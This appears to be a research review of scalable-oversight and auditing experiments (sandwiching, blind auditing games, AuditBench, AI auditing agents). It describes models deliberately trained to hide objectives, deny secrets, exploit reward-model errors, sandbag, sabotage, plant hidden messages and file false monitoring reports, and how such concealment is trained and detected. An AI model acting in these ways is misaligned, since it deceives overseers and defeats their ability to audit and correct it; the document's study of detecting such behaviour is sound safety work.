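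No study described here validates a stand-in in this way, and a successful validation might not last. Erramilli's backdoor tests compared a probe that read activations just after the model was asked for a verdict with one that read them without that request. On average, the probe without the request missed fewer backdoors with Qwen2.5-7B (2.7 against 3.9) but more with Qwen3.5-9B (6.6 against 2.0). If the better probe can change between versions of the same model family, researchers should expect to recheck a stand-in whenever the target changes.

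## Sandwiching experiments with and without tools

In the experiments on meals, apartments and hotel reviews, participants knew enough about the subject to make their own guesses. Oversight is harder when the target model is better at the task than the overseer. Sandwiching reproduces this situation by using a model that performs a task better than the participants but worse than experts.

### Three roles

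Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in a forum post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, but it tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had it.

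A sandwiching experiment involves non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help. The model can do the task better than they can, but does not reliably do so. The experts only grade the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to make a coding model perform as well as one that software engineers have trained. In another, people who speak only one of the two languages oversee a translation model.

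In a comment on the post, Cotra endorses a strict rule that no data from the experts may enter the training process. If the non-experts could consult a doctor, their success would be poor evidence about tasks where there are no experts to consult.

Cotra's post lists several kinds of help that non-experts might get, such as assistant models that explain technical terms. Another is having models explain their behaviour in simpler terms, which Cotra thought could fit under debate or interpretability, so evidence from model internals was a candidate from the start. A reader of the post suggested an easier goal than matching the experts, which is to check whether people supervise better with a tool than without it (oversight uplift).

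### The first experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the previously untested sandwiching proposal into an experiment. They describe a full research programme as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and the experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The aim is a method that works in the inner loop at the first attempt, because outside the laboratory there may be no experts to correct a failure.

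Their own experiment relaxed the proposal in two ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it or look inside it. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts to grade the answers.

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other used QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Most adults could answer its questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes. This time limit made them non-experts, while the model had the full text.

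Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
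| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, unlike the average human-AI combination in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. They did so by cross-examining the model. On the exam questions, some participants asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and searched the text for it. These are all black-box checks, so a white-box tool would have to improve results beyond what they already achieve.

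The model also made people overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote of four people reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it.

Two features of the experiment make the gains harder to interpret. In each task, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants for outperforming the model without help (the two scored 84% and 89%). The design requires people who know less than the model, but the exclusions also removed those the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that real overseers don't get, so they could learn when to trust the model. This probably made little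 difference, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

The experiment matters today as the origin of the method, because its model has long been superseded. Qwen3.6-27B has about half as many parameters and scores 86% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam test, according to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. Current models would score close to the experts on the original questions, so a new experiment needs harder ones.

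### The share of the gap that a tool closes

The protocol itself has barely changed. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, keep the same three roles, and state that the effect of an oversight method can be measured by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. One way to turn this into a number is to calculate how much of the gap a tool closes:

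gap closed = (score with the tool − score without it) / (expert score − score without it)

This measure resembles the normalized gain that Mayne and colleagues used for predictions, but it uses the experts' score instead of a perfect score. If conversation with the model counts as the tool, Bowman and colleagues' participants closed 18.2 points of the 32.8-point gap (55%) on the exam questions and 63% of the gap on the stories. These shares are rough, partly because the expert score for the exam is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would achieve.

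The same result can look quite different depending on the measure. Zhou and colleagues studied people who want a website but cannot specify it properly. Their system breaks the design into a tree of small questions, which users answer by choosing or ranking options. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the resulting specification met 55.4% of the user's requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation. They report this as a 54% improvement. If a perfect specification stands in for the expert's, the system closed 30% of the gap between ordinary conversation and the expert with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

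In the main results, language models played the users and another language model graded the specifications. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated users against real ones, but an AI stand-in for a non-expert can still behave differently in important ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. In one of its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the judge, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after it heard a single adviser argue a case, mostly because it abandoned correct answers.

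### Crossing conversation with internal evidence

Researchers can test internal evidence in a sandwiching experiment by independently varying whether participants may talk to the target and whether they see internal evidence, which gives four conditions. The scores below are invented, and the experts in this example score 90.

| | Without internal evidence | With internal evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
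| **Without conversation** | 50 | 60 |
| **With conversation** | 70 | 74 |

The evidence adds ten points for people who cannot talk to the target, closing a quarter of the gap, and four points for people who can, closing a fifth of the remaining gap. The smaller gain suggests that the conversation already gives people some of the information the tool provides. Most real overseers can talk to the target, so the four-point gain is the relevant one, but an experiment without the conversation conditions would have measured only the ten-point gain.

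The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose a probe marks one of the target's claims as doubtful. A non-expert who can talk to the target can question it about that claim, but one who can't may have no idea what to do with the warning. The evidence might then add eight points with conversation and one without.

In the conditions without conversation, the target still has to process the question to produce activations to read, but participants must not see its reply. The researchers could run the target on each answer option and show participants only a probe's score for each. They should show the same scores to people who can talk to the target, so that both groups use the same tool. They can use a placebo tool to check whether people respond merely to extra numbers on the screen.

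The ban on expert help also applies to the tool. If doctors label the medical statements used to train a probe, the probe's scores pass the doctors' knowledge on to the participants. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids this by training probes on questions that people can answer reliably and using them on harder ones. It counts the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

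Such a probe may learn the wrong thing from the easy questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested probing and prompting methods on data with a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth, and the feature misled all of them. According to the paper, earlier evaluations on tidier data may have been too optimistic. In a sandwiching experiment, the non-experts would have trouble noticing this failure because they cannot check the answers the probe gets wrong.

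The fraction of the gap closed is a poor measure when the gap is small. If people who converse with the model score 88% and experts score 90%, one extra correct answer in 100 closes half the gap. Researchers should report the four scores as well. They would also need more questions than Bowman and colleagues used, since a gain of four points on 100 questions could easily be due to chance.

### The closest existing experiment

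No published study appears to have run this design with human participants. Bowman and colleagues mention interpretability as a way to obtain knowledge that their method might have missed, but did not try it. The tools may be one obstacle. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser-based tool for non-experts, observes that research tools for studying a model's internals are designed for people with a background that non-experts lack.

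The closest experiment uses language models as overseers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained target models to use a secret but deny knowing it, and asked a smaller model to guess the secret. In one version, the target is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that follows instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The researchers chose an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the overseer because it cannot decode Base64. It therefore lacks a skill that the target has, like the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment.

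The overseer could receive the target's active sparse-autoencoder features or the output of a logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. Both tools consistently raised the overseer's success rate above simple baselines. But prefilling, a black-box method, was the most effective in every setting. In prefilling, the researchers write the opening of the target's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the target continue.

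This is encouraging for white-box tools, though an overseer who can prefill replies may have less use for them. The task is also closer to an auditing game than to Cotra's proposal, because the overseer looks for a planted fact instead of supervising work she could not do herself.

### An observer built from the target's own weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* addresses a related question with AI overseers: whether access to a target's internals can make up for being less capable. The target is Qwen3.6-27B. A conversation with it normally has a user and an assistant, and the researchers added an observer, a third role that answers questions about the assistant. The same network produces the observer's answers, so the observer can draw on the activations as well as the text. (Training alters the weights slightly, so these activations are close to the original assistant's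 but not identical.)

The observer first learned to predict features of the assistant's next reply, and to describe replies the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. It then learned to reason about harder questions, including how editing the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. The researchers tested it on five kinds of misconduct that were not in its training data.

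| Benchmark | What the overseer must judge | Items | Observer's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Whether the assistant adopted the user's moral verdict | 1,500 | 0.863 |
| Lies under pressure | Whether it changed a science answer because the user stated a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | Whether a coding step games an impossible test | 40 | 0.985 |
| WeirdChat | Whether it falsely claimed to have run code or to be human | 400 | 0.984 |
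| Value leakage | Whether a numerical estimate shifts when, for example, a donation depends on it | 262 | 0.890 |

The next table compares its average with those of other overseers on the same transcripts.

| Overseer | What it can use | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained observer | Transcript and activations | 0.907 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model | Transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Activations | 0.796 |
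| The assistant, asked about its own conduct | Transcript and activations | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | Transcript | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | Transcript | 0.647 |

The observer, a weaker overseer with inside access, beat GLM-5.3, a stronger one without it, but only after training. The activation oracle did worse than GLM-5.3, and so did the assistant when asked about its own conduct, despite having full access to its own activations. Training the assistant to be more honest in general raised its score to 0.864, also above GLM-5.3. When the overseers reasoned before answering, the observer's lead disappeared (0.823 against 0.822). The researchers suspect this is largely due to the answer format, because an overseer that reasons has to state one rough probability.

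The researchers cite the low scores of two outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, as evidence of privileged access. The appendix strengthens the suspicion that these models simply learned poorly from the data. On WeirdChat, every version of the two models scored between 0.52 and 0.63, not far above guessing, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 without any such training. An outside model evidently does not need the assistant's activations to recognise a false claim to be human, so the two models must have failed for some other reason. (The appendix also lists an average of at most 0.663 for Inkling-Small, rather than the 0.684 in the main text.) A fairer test would train an outside model until it could at least match GLM-5.3 on the easy cases.

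Access to the assistant's internals looks more useful before the assistant has replied, when an outside overseer has only the user's prompt to read. In a separate test with 489 multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next reply, the activation oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63%, the untrained assistant 58% and GLM-5.3 48%. The oracle had been trained on similar questions, but the assistant beat GLM-5.3 by ten points without special training.

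The study measures the observer's accuracy, not how much it helps anyone else. To measure uplift, researchers could compare GLM-5.3's verdicts with and without the observer's answers. Cases that are harder to check by other means would also help, because for sycophancy, lies under pressure and value leakage, as with the CHIVE claims, an overseer who can query the assistant could find the answer by editing the prompt.

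### Missing experts and honest targets

Sandwiching needs someone who can recognise a good answer. In an appendix, Cotra considers models that outperform every human at a task, so no expert can grade the result. She starts by assuming that a method that has worked in several sandwiching experiments has a good chance of continuing to work. That assumption is reasonable for a method such as splitting a problem into smaller ones, but less so for methods that rely on evidence from a model's internals. A probe that works on today's models may fail on a more capable one, and without experts, people might not notice.

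Another reader of the post doubted that practice would solve the problem. He compared the non-expert to a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, and the model to her lawyer. Although people have faced this situation for centuries, he would still expect an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract.

The other limitation is that the target model usually isn't trying to mislead anyone. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' study made many mistakes, but often because it reasoned badly or lacked the facts. In those cases, internal evidence could at best have shown that the assistant was unsure. Such evidence could be more useful when a model represents the right answer but gives a different one, though few sandwiching experiments include such cases. Cotra concedes that her projects are not designed to expose a model that behaves well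 only during training, but she expects milder forms of this behaviour to appear first, when researchers can still study them.

Some researchers create an adversary by telling a model what to argue. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a weaker model questions a stronger consultant told to defend the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that this can make the consultant artificially unhelpful, because it may have to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. The consultant may also be a weaker adversary than a model with its own reasons to deceive. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which people argued both sides before a non-expert judge, acknowledges that its dishonest debaters may have missed the most effective strategies.

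Assigned roles also cause a problem for white-box tools. The instruction to defend a wrong answer is part of the target's prompt, so a probe may detect the instruction instead of a belief that the target is concealing. Participants would then catch the false answers in the experiment, but the probe might fail on a model that deceives without being told to.

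## Blind audits by human teams

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a particular flaw. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the red team did and reports what it thinks is wrong. The red team checks the report against the flaw it implanted, so an auditing game, unlike a sandwiching experiment, needs no outside experts to grade the result.

The flaw can be something no expert could identify from the model's answers, such as a hidden motive. To measure how much an interpretability tool improves oversight, researchers would give the same model to several comparable blue teams, some with the tool and some without.

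### Choosing a trigger from eight options

An early version of the design used an image classifier and many participants. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted 12 trojans in the classifier. A trojan is a flaw that makes a model give a wrong output whenever a certain trigger is present. For example, the classifier learned to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were visual styles covering the whole image, such as jellybeans, and four were everyday objects.

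The researchers altered about one training image in 3,000 to implant each patch or style. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test would have given little sign of the trojans. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper says he chose trojans because the right answer is known, they are easy to implant, and searching for them resembles practical debugging.

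The study compared nine white-box tools that synthesise or select images to show what drives the classifier towards a given output. These tools can reveal a trigger that appears in none of the auditor's own images.

| Tool | How it finds images | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TABOR | Reconstructs a trigger, with limits on its size | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation (four versions) | Creates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron | One version among the best, two among the worst |
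| Adversarial patch | Adjusts the pixels of a patch until it fools the classifier | Intermediate |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Adjusts an image generator until its patches fool the classifier | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Searches about 265,000 natural images for ones that the classifier represents like a successful synthetic patch | Among the best |

The researchers surveyed 1,000 people. A separate group of 100 saw the output of each of the nine tools, and the remaining 100 saw the output of all nine together. For each trojan, participants looked at ten images from their tool and chose the trigger from eight options. Nobody took more than one survey, so participants could not carry answers over from one tool to another.

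Guessing would score 12.5%, and no single tool let people find the right trigger more than half the time. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* (2024), a page about a follow-up competition, gives the record to beat as 49%. The nine tools worked better together than any one did alone, because they succeeded on different trojans. None of them reliably revealed the style triggers, which limited the scores. A tool that made the other eight triggers obvious but left people guessing about the four styles would score about 71%.

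These scores do not quite measure uplift, because no group answered the questions without a tool. The 12.5% expected from random guessing may be the wrong baseline, since people who see useless images do not necessarily choose at random. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with TABOR, whose images looked like noise but sometimes resembled the correct option more than the others. Showing another group images from an unmodified classifier would have given a better baseline.

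Participants also had an easier task than a real auditor. The researchers had set each tool to examine the output that the trojan produced, so participants didn't have to work out which of the classifier's 1,000 categories was suspicious. They also chose their answer from eight options, and it is easier to recognise a fork in a list than to name it unprompted.

The study separately tested 16 methods that highlight the influential parts of an image, like the heatmaps in the study by Colin and colleagues. This test had no participants, and the researchers instead measured how closely the highlighted area matched a patch trigger in the image. Fifteen of the 16 methods failed to consistently beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier. Casper points out in the interview that even a successful method of this kind would have limited value for debugging, because an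 auditor who already has images that show the bug can study them directly.

### Naming a trigger without options

The researchers had also implanted four secret object triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which outside teams tried to identify these triggers by any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon.

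This result is more impressive than the survey scores because the entrants had no list of options. But most of them used methods they had developed themselves, so it is hard to separate the quality of a tool from the skill of its developers.

Both perfect entries also compared the altered classifier with a normal one. One of them, TextCAVs, ranked concepts by how much more they influenced the altered classifier than an unaltered model trained on the same kind of images. Such a comparison is a sensible way to find a trojan that somebody added to a sound model, but an auditor may have no sound version to compare against if the flaw developed during ordinary training.

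### A model with a hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which the auditors chose what to investigate. The red team had trained the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to please reward models, which are separate AI systems that score a chatbot's replies during training in imitation of human judgement.

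The red team invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. They trained the target on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The target also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. At first its answers readily revealed that it was pursuing high scores, so the red team also trained it to conceal this.

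Four teams of researchers then investigated the target, with different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three could search a representative sample of the data, and the fourth had no access to it. After a period of open investigation, the red team told all four teams about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list everything else the target did for the same reason. To be correct, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify all 52 behaviours.

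In conversation, the teams noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the target justified as adding depth of flavour. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also prefilled replies with the start of a private note about something the target should not mention, and it sometimes continued the note by naming reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders.

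Three teams succeeded, and the one without the training data failed. The successful teams' breakthrough was finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors. They could then compile the full list by reading the documents or asking the target what it knew about such errors. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents after 90 minutes of work.

### Sparse autoencoders or training data

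That researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents. The team gave the target prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training passages about errors in reward models, which led the team to the documents.

Here the autoencoder worked as an index to the training data, which contained the answer. Anthropic also tested semantic search, a simpler index that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, without using the target's internals. Given the same sentence as the query, it found the relevant documents just as effectively. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so the autoencoder may have succeeded because of this similarity rather than because it had revealed a secret.

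The autoencoder did have an advantage when the starting point was a specific behaviour. A semantic search of the data using the text of a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes, but the features active while the target wrote such a recipe included some related to reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features helped cause the target to add chocolate. Semantic search cannot provide such causal evidence. However, the researchers already knew the hidden objective when they ran this test, so it does not show that a blind auditor would have picked out the right features from those about cooking.

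All three teams with the data succeeded, so the game cannot show how much the autoencoder improved the success rate. The autoencoder might have saved time, but the 90-minute figure came from one researcher, and a different researcher might have found the documents just as quickly by searching. Anthropic concludes that the work does not establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

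Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a later audit, where a natural-language autoencoder added nothing once auditors could search the relevant documents. Both results depend on there being a small set of documents that explains the problem. Anthropic does not expect real flaws to have such a convenient source, and an outside auditor may have no access to the training data at all. An autoencoder could be more useful in those conditions, but testing this would require comparing teams with and without one when neither group can search the data. The game could not make this comparison because only one team was unable to search the data.

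### What four teams can establish

The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective in a language model when the training data contains an explanation. One success would have been enough to show this. The researchers also got a detailed record of what worked, which gave them the idea for the comparison with semantic search.

Three successes in four attempts provide very little information about how often blind audits succeed, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The failure of the only team without the data is also weak evidence that data access was decisive. If one of four equally capable teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The successful teams' accounts are much stronger evidence that the data mattered, because all three traced their answers to the same documents.

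Teams also differ in skill. If the strongest team receives the tool, the team's skill will look like a benefit of the tool. Random assignment prevents systematic bias, but with two teams in each condition, one exceptional researcher can still determine the result. Anthropic acknowledges in a 2025 post that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

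One remedy is to have every team do two audits, one with the tool and one without, and compare each team's two results. A team that has learned what the flaw is cannot audit the same target again, so the red team has to implant a different flaw for the second audit. The two flaws may not be equally hard to find, so half of the teams should use the tool on one and half on the other. Half should also start with the tool and half without, since practice is likely to improve the second result. For example, a team that found a revealing set of documents in the first audit will probably look for one straight away in the second.

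Publishing the results creates a similar problem for people who never took part. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the target in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test auditing techniques on it. Researchers who have read about the original game already know the target's secret, so they can use the copy to develop a tool but cannot audit it blind.

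Casper and colleagues could recruit 1,000 people because interpreting a few images takes little time or expertise. However, their participants did not choose what to investigate, follow up suspicions or decide when to stop, and an expert auditor might need the most help with these tasks. Anthropic addressed the shortage of experts by replacing them with AI investigators, which can repeat the same audit with no memory of the solution.

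### Looking for a flaw that must be there

A real auditor does not know whether the target has a serious flaw. The teams in the hidden-objective game knew that something was wrong with their model, and later learned of one specific symptom. Casper and colleagues' participants knew that one of the eight options was correct. Knowing there is something to find encourages people to keep looking and to take small oddities seriously, so a real audit might end much sooner.

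A game with one flawed target also cannot measure false alarms. Suppose auditors using a tool flag 90% of flawed models but also 20% of sound ones. The tool would do well in a game where every target is flawed. But if only five of 100 models were flawed, auditors would flag an average of 4.5 flawed models and 19 sound ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

Red teams can include models with no implanted flaw in a blind audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. He worked with an automated agent that generated test conversations, and classified all five models correctly within the allotted two hours. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average.

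The saboteurs were relatively easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide their behaviour. The audit also relied mainly on conversation transcripts, so it did not test an interpretability tool. But the harmless models let the researchers check whether the auditor suspected every model. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

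The auditor found some worrying behavior even in the harmless models. One of them, asked to monitor another AI system, gave a plainly false report. If he had received only that model and known that it contained a flaw, he might have concluded that the false reporting was the flaw he was looking for.

Including harmless models among those being audited can make an auditing game much harder. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included them in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and found that black-box access was not enough for a blue team to identify the models that underperformed on purpose.

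## Audits by AI investigators of models with implanted behaviours

An AI investigator is a language model that carries out an audit by itself. It prompts the target model, calls tools, reads their output and reports what appears to be wrong. Each run starts with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times with a tool and many times without it, then compare the success rates.

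In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic presented three auditing agents. They tested one on the hidden-objective game that four human teams had played, and it succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts, since four independent runs that each succeed 13% of the time would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

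Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying, found seven of ten implanted behaviours. A person still had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning the hidden-objective game. But the team had used that game to develop the investigator, so the investigator's results on it may not be typical. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, and a tool that helps them might not help a human auditor.

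### The AuditBench targets

A game with one target can't show whether a tool helps with other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools across 56 targets. They made the targets by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. Every target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

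Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One target gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is generating training data.

To implant a behaviour through transcripts, the team trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To implant it through documents, they trained the model on 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The model began to show the behaviour after training on these texts.

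Many of the new targets admitted their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a March 2026 summary that document-trained targets confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. To train the targets not to confess, the team instructed a separate model to play a version of PRISM-4 that had the behaviour, used adversarial prompts to make it confess, and had a language model rewrite its replies without the admissions. They then trained half of the targets to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO was more effective.

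The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always set the target's system prompt and converse with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it narrows its findings to ten predictions. Another language model then judges whether any of them captures the implanted behaviour. In each configuration, the team ran the investigator 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 investigations.

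### Ten guesses and no penalty

This criterion does not penalise wrong answers, so an investigator that names the right behaviour and nine wrong ones scores the same as one that names only the right behaviour. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up all ten.

An agent could also do fairly well by guessing common flaws without any investigation. If it always predicted the same ten quirks, and four of them were among the 14 behaviours, it would succeed on 16 of the 56 targets, or 29%. None of the 13 configurations measures how well the investigator can guess without contacting the target, so it is hard to say how much of any success rate comes from auditing. This affects comparisons between tools less, because the investigator has ten guesses in every configuration.

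The criterion can still distort uplift. If the investigator lists the right answer ninth with chat alone and first with a tool, the uplift is zero, although the tool would save a real auditor a lot of work. The design also penalises false leads too little. They lower the score only when they crowd out the right answer, and because every target has an implanted behaviour, the investigator can't wrongly flag a sound model. The five-model audit by Treutlein and colleagues could detect such false positives because it included two harmless models.

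Allowing several guesses is reasonable, though, because the targets kept some quirks of the original Llama model, and an investigator that reports one of these has found something true. The team also discovered a quirk it had introduced by accident. In a scan of 11,060 investigation transcripts, about a fifth contained a reply in which the target went on to write the user's next message. The cause was an error in the KTO data, where an average of 11% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. Without the scan, investigators might have kept investigating this flaw, which was not in the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and repeated all the experiments.

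### What the tools added

The most successful tools were black-box. Besides prefilling, they included user sampling, in which the target writes the user's side of the conversation, and text completion, in which it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of the three has a plain version, which the investigator operates itself, and a scaffolded version, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them on the target and returns all the results.

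The table gives success rates over all 56 targets.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

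Much of the leading tool's score comes from how the team made the targets. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained targets after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded on only about 31% of runs with transcript-trained targets. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 will readily produce more of them when it continues raw text.

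The five white-box tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, a logit lens and two kinds of steering, one towards honesty and one towards the state that prefilling produces. Their average effect depended on how the target model was trained.

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average change in success with a white-box tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
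| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than one point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Over all four groups, the gains and losses almost cancel, in large part because of honesty steering. The other four white-box tools average about three points above chat alone overall and about 11 points above it on the easiest group, as calculated from the published averages. The activation oracle and prefill-based steering did best, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

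Transcript-trained targets with KTO were the hardest group. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on them, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If AuditBench had contained only document-trained targets with supervised fine-tuning, white-box tools would have looked useful and scaffolded text completion would have looked close to a solution.

Tools could make a large difference for individual behaviours. With chat alone, investigators identified a document-trained target's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder they did so in eight, because features about AI governance and regulation prompted them to ask about AI policy. They succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. However, the team had tuned its tools on 12 targets, including this one, so these results may overstate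 how well the tools work.

None of the white-box tools helped on the target that favours Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, raised success to 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts, both with supervised fine-tuning. The target wrote messages from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigators then checked how it treated staff of different AI companies.

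The comparison between black-box and white-box tools was not entirely even. A single call to a scaffolded tool could return 100 of the target's replies, and the investigator could steer the call with a hint. Tool output didn't count towards the investigator's 25,000-token limit. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle took no instructions and reported on the same 50 generic prompts every time. The oracle answered only one default question, so the investigator could not ask it about a suspected political bias. AuditBench also lacks a scaffolded version of ordinary chat. Such a tool would show how much of the black-box tools' advantage comes from their special ways of sampling and how much from sending the target many varied prompts.

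### Three causes of the tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for the gap.

One problem is that investigators underused their tools. In two-thirds of their runs, investigators with plain text completion never called it. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably. Those with prefilling often began the target's reply with words it would probably have written anyway. The gap of 17 to 23 points between the plain and scaffolded versions is the clearest sign that the underlying technique was sound and the investigators used it badly, although the scaffolded versions also gathered far more data.

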